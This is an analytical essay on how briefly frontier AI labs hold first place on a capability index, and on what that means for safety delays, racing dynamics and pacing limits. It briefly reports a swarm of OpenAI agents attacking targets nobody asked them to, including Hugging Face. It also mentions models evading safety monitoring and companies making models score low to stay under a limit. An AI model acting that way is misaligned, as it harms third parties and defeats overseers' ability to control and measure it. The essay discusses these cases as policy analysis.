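If the announced version was already as good as the released one, o1 led for three days instead of 98, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never led. OpenAI would have held first place continuously for 432 days, from September 2024 to November 2025, which is longer than its lead with GPT-4.

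Epoch AI has no score for the December version, which may have been weaker. It would have taken the lead only if it scored above o1's 142.74 points. If it scored between that and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 144.92, it would have led for 95 days, until Google released its model in March.

### If Claude Mythos Preview had counted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to offer it to the public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access for defensive security work. Epoch's July table has no score for the model.

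The nearest substitute is Anthropic's own version of the index, which is only roughly comparable with the public one. The blog article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives scores of about 161 for Mythos Preview and 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, read off Anthropic's chart. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

The model would score roughly 161 on the public scale if that figure is used as it stands, or about 163.5 if the eight-point gain is added to Opus 4.6's public score of 155.55. Either score would have put it ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which led at the time with 157.91.

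On the lower estimate, Mythos Preview would have led for 16 days, until GPT-5.5 Pro came out with a score of 161.29. On the higher estimate, GPT-5.5 Pro would never have led, and Anthropic would have stayed in front for 149 days, until GPT-6 Astra arrived on 3 September, compared with 86 days if only public models count.

The next table shows how each change would affect the July results. OpenAI's share covers the 784 days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro.

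| Change to the count | Median finished lead after GPT-4 (days) | OpenAI's share of time in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 78% |
| o3 from December 2024, with its April score | 45.5 | 81% |
| Mythos Preview from April 2026, at 161 | 41 | 76% |
| Mythos Preview from April 2026, at 163.5 | 42 | 76% |

So the typical lead would still be six or seven weeks. The choice affects who led in particular months much more than the overall pattern.

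Analyses of cybersecurity tests differ on how far ahead Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score. According to a summary on the research wiki jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* instead found the two models almost level, with very wide uncertainty. If that is right, the public could use a model about as good as Mythos Preview at these tasks 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

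Later releases are harder to classify as public or restricted. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners.

These safeguards can affect scores. deeplearning.ai's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered in its place on about 8% of tasks. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5 independently, but Fable 5 narrowly missed first place in the July table, so the same model without the safeguards might well have been first.

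### How long do companies keep models to themselves?

Mythos Preview is also one of the few models for which the start of internal use is known. Anthropic made an early version available to its own staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review, and announced the model six weeks later. The public first got a model of that class when Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days after staff got Mythos Preview.

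The known delays for other models start and end at different stages, so they can't be averaged.

| Model | Starting point | End point | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | Public release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Partner access, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
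| Gemini 4 Argon | Partner access, 30 September 2026 | Public release, 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

A six-week delay is nearly as long as the typical lead. At 16 points a year, the top score rises by 1.8 points in six weeks, slightly more than the median margin by which a new leader beats the previous one. A company could take first place while a rival already had a better, unreleased model.

If every company waited equally long to release a finished model, the public ranking would show the right order, only late. But suppose company A finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while company B finishes a slightly worse one in February and releases it in March. The ranking would put B first for a month, although A had the better model throughout.

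Counting Mythos Preview from 24 February would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI's public models from that day, but OpenAI may have been using GPT-5.5 internally by then. A fair comparison would need the same kind of date, and a score, for every company's internal models.

A public ranking can show, within measurement error, which company had released the highest-scoring model by a given date. A company's public score is only a minimum for its best in-house model. If Google trails OpenAI by three points in the ranking, for example, its best in-house model may be three points behind OpenAI's, level with it or ahead.

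Unreleased models also affect the lag of open-weight models, because closed labs may have better systems than the ones they sell. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it was 6.5 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model. It was 10 to 12 points behind Mythos Preview, which adds two to four months to the gap at the usual pace. Moonshot may also have had a better model in-house, but nobody outside the company could have downloaded it.

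## What do short leads mean for safety, policy and customers?

Short leads can make caution look like a disadvantage, because a company that holds back a finished model for more testing may see a rival release a better one in the meantime. Based on the published scores, a two-week delay would have made almost no difference, but a delay of two or three months would often have kept a model from ranking first. It is much less clear how much losing first place hurts a company.

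### What does a delay cost?

For the 15 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.4 Pro, the median time until a rival did better was 72 days. The table shows how many of the 15 would have come out after a better rival model, or on the same day, if each had been delayed while its rivals kept to their actual release dates.

| Delay | Leaders released too late |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 of 15 |
| 42 days | 5 of 15 |
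| 60 days | 6 of 15 |
| 90 days | 10 of 15 |

With a 42-day delay, Google would never have led. Rivals might have reacted to a delay by taking more time themselves, so these figures are probably too high.

All four delays come from recent announcements by Anthropic. In late November 2026, the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Such a wait restricts a model's use in research but not its sale, so it would delay later models more than the current one.

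### How long do outside testers get?

Outside testers usually get less time with a model before its release than a typical lead lasts. METR had about three weeks with o3 and about four with GPT-5, in each case a little under half as long as the model then held the lead.

An important finding about a model can come just before its launch, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, and OpenAI launched the model two days later. The company had been preparing safeguards for weeks and gave only a limited set of organisations access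 on the first day, but outsiders had very little time to question its conclusion before the launch.

A company can test a model while it prepares for launch, so testing need not shorten its lead. But if a test finds a serious problem, fixing it may take much longer than the test did.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about narrow leads into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

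score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI succeeds with a probability of 80% and causes a disaster with a probability of 20%.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

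Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The second-placed team can win only if it undercuts the leader's safety by more than the capability gap between them. Its prize is then worth at most the leader's safety minus the gap. If it lets the leader win, it gets the leader's safety × (1 − enmity). Setting the two equal gives the highest safety level that the leader can afford before the second team has a reason to undercut it:

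leader's safety = gap / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

In this model, a narrow lead strongly discourages caution. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a gap of 0.4 can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the probability of disaster is 20%. If the gap is only 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%.

The paper also covers races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the maximum capability is 2, twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

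| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely here. Surprisingly, so does knowing more about each team's capability. A team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, even a very strong team cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

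There are exceptions. Adding teams lowers the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win. Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low.

### How well does the model fit?

The ECI data show a close contest like the one in the model. The median step between leaders was 1.6 points, and three companies have taken first place. But there is no way to convert ECI points into the units the model uses for capability gaps, so we can't use the data to estimate how careful a leader could be about safety without losing its lead.

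What companies know about each other falls somewhere between the model's cases. Everyone can see the scores of released models, but not those of models still in-house, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence METR had found most useful, because it could help competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI instead published data on its training progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that drawback. The disclosure would be a danger in the racing model, but the model leaves out the main reason for it, which is that rivals can't agree on a limit that nobody can measure. Armstrong and colleagues do note that secrecy can hinder trust.

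The model's least realistic assumption is that there is a single race with one winner. First place on the ECI has changed about 20 times since GPT-4, and the competition has continued. The second team in the model gambles because it will never get another chance, but a company that can expect to retake the lead in a few months has much less reason to gamble.

That could change if one lead let a company pull away for good. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors has sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026. If the company with the best model can improve it faster than rivals can improve theirs, a seven-week lead at the right moment might be decisive. I am wary of that conclusion, though, because leads had not become longer by November.

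Another of the model's assumptions is that safety always slows development. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, objected that teams need some safety for their AI to work at all. That is surely true of an agent that people are meant to trust with their files. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI responded by strengthening its monitoring. But the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

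### Do customers follow the leader?

If customers stay when a rival takes first place, a company loses little by being overtaken for seven weeks. No public record of revenue or market share seems detailed enough to compare with the changes of leader, so the evidence on whether customers stay is indirect.

Customers who stayed with one company have often given up little capability. Someone who always used OpenAI's best public model would have been at most about three points behind the leader from GPT-4's release until Claude Fable 5.2 opened a five-point gap in November 2026. A three-point gap can be noticeable on some tasks, but OpenAI usually closed it within weeks, and moving a company's software and staff to a new model also takes time.

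Customers who stayed with Anthropic would have given up more capability during the switch to reasoning models. On Anthropic's version of the index, o1 scored 142.5 and the best Claude model of the time scored 133. That gap lasted from December 2024 to February 2025.

Commercial success doesn't track first place closely. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race, citing two consecutive profitable quarters and its plans to sell shares. But GPT-6 Astra was first on the ECI that week, and OpenAI had led for all but about three weeks of the first half of the year. Customers may have preferred Claude for particular work, such as coding, or for reasons that no benchmark covers.

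Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced the six-week delay, according to Nolan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that any pause is commercially ruinous.

Close competition also benefits society. A company with a long, wide lead could set prices and conditions as it liked, and governments would depend on it for the best models. No company has that much power when several good alternatives are a few points behind. Policies that slow every company down equally would preserve this competition better than policies that leave only one or two companies competing.

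### Safety policies that depend on rivals

All three companies that have led the ECI have safety policies that take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

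Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones had passed a danger threshold or was about to. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little extra risk. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one in which its promise to delay dangerous development depends largely on whether it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind said in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

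These clauses are sensible because one company's strict safeguards may achieve little if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere without protection. But when leads are short, a rival will usually have a model of similar strength within a few months, so whether the clauses apply depends mostly on how good the rival's safeguards are. Companies would then be judging their competitors' safeguards with a commercial interest in the answer. A promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead is weaker still if no company keeps such a lead for long.

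The wording of safety frameworks can change quickly. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It said a framework to codify this was still in progress.

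### Can the companies slow down together?

In a statement reproduced in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. OpenAI similarly says that pausing both training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants rules requiring every lab to show that its safeguards work before crossing an agreed threshold, but it has not settled where that threshold should be.

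*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and proposes laws that require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators embedded in the companies, along with limits on the pace of AI development. The essay also describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

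Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself while its members fight over market share. Short leads also make a common limit harder to agree on. Any such limit favours whichever company is ahead when it starts, and because first place changes every few weeks, each company has a reason to want it to start just after its own next release. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are also legally difficult without government support.

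### Kaplan's proposal

A common limit also needs a measure of capability, and the companies disagree about which one to use. Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's data on 13 models to calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

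Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the argument, with scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

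| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI (Anthropic's version) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 each took first place on the public index, and their scores rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. A limit on loss set just below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the much stronger o3. It could also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Lorica (2026) warns in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

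Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that a loss limit would be useful but weaker than other proposals. They also think companies could game it. For instance, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would presumably look worse at predicting ordinary text than it was.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures: a capability score (such as the ECI) taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for unreleased models. Anthropic has already published some measurements of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well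 people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

The essay also weakens the case for limits based on computing power. Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research.

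If frontier models need so little compute, an agreement that monitors only the largest data centres could miss some of these models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for such proposals. A reply pointed out that the claim covered only "most" models, so the strongest Claude models may have used more compute. Even so, a rival that learned the methods could catch up without first building an enormous data centre, which may be one reason leads are so short.

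Errors in the ECI would matter more if it were used as a limit than they do in a ranking. A refit can move a model's score by one point, which is about 17 days of progress at the 2026 pace of about 22 points a year. Companies now have a reason to tune their models to score as high as possible, but a limit would give a company approaching it a reason to make its model score lower. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a model was weak or had been made to score low.
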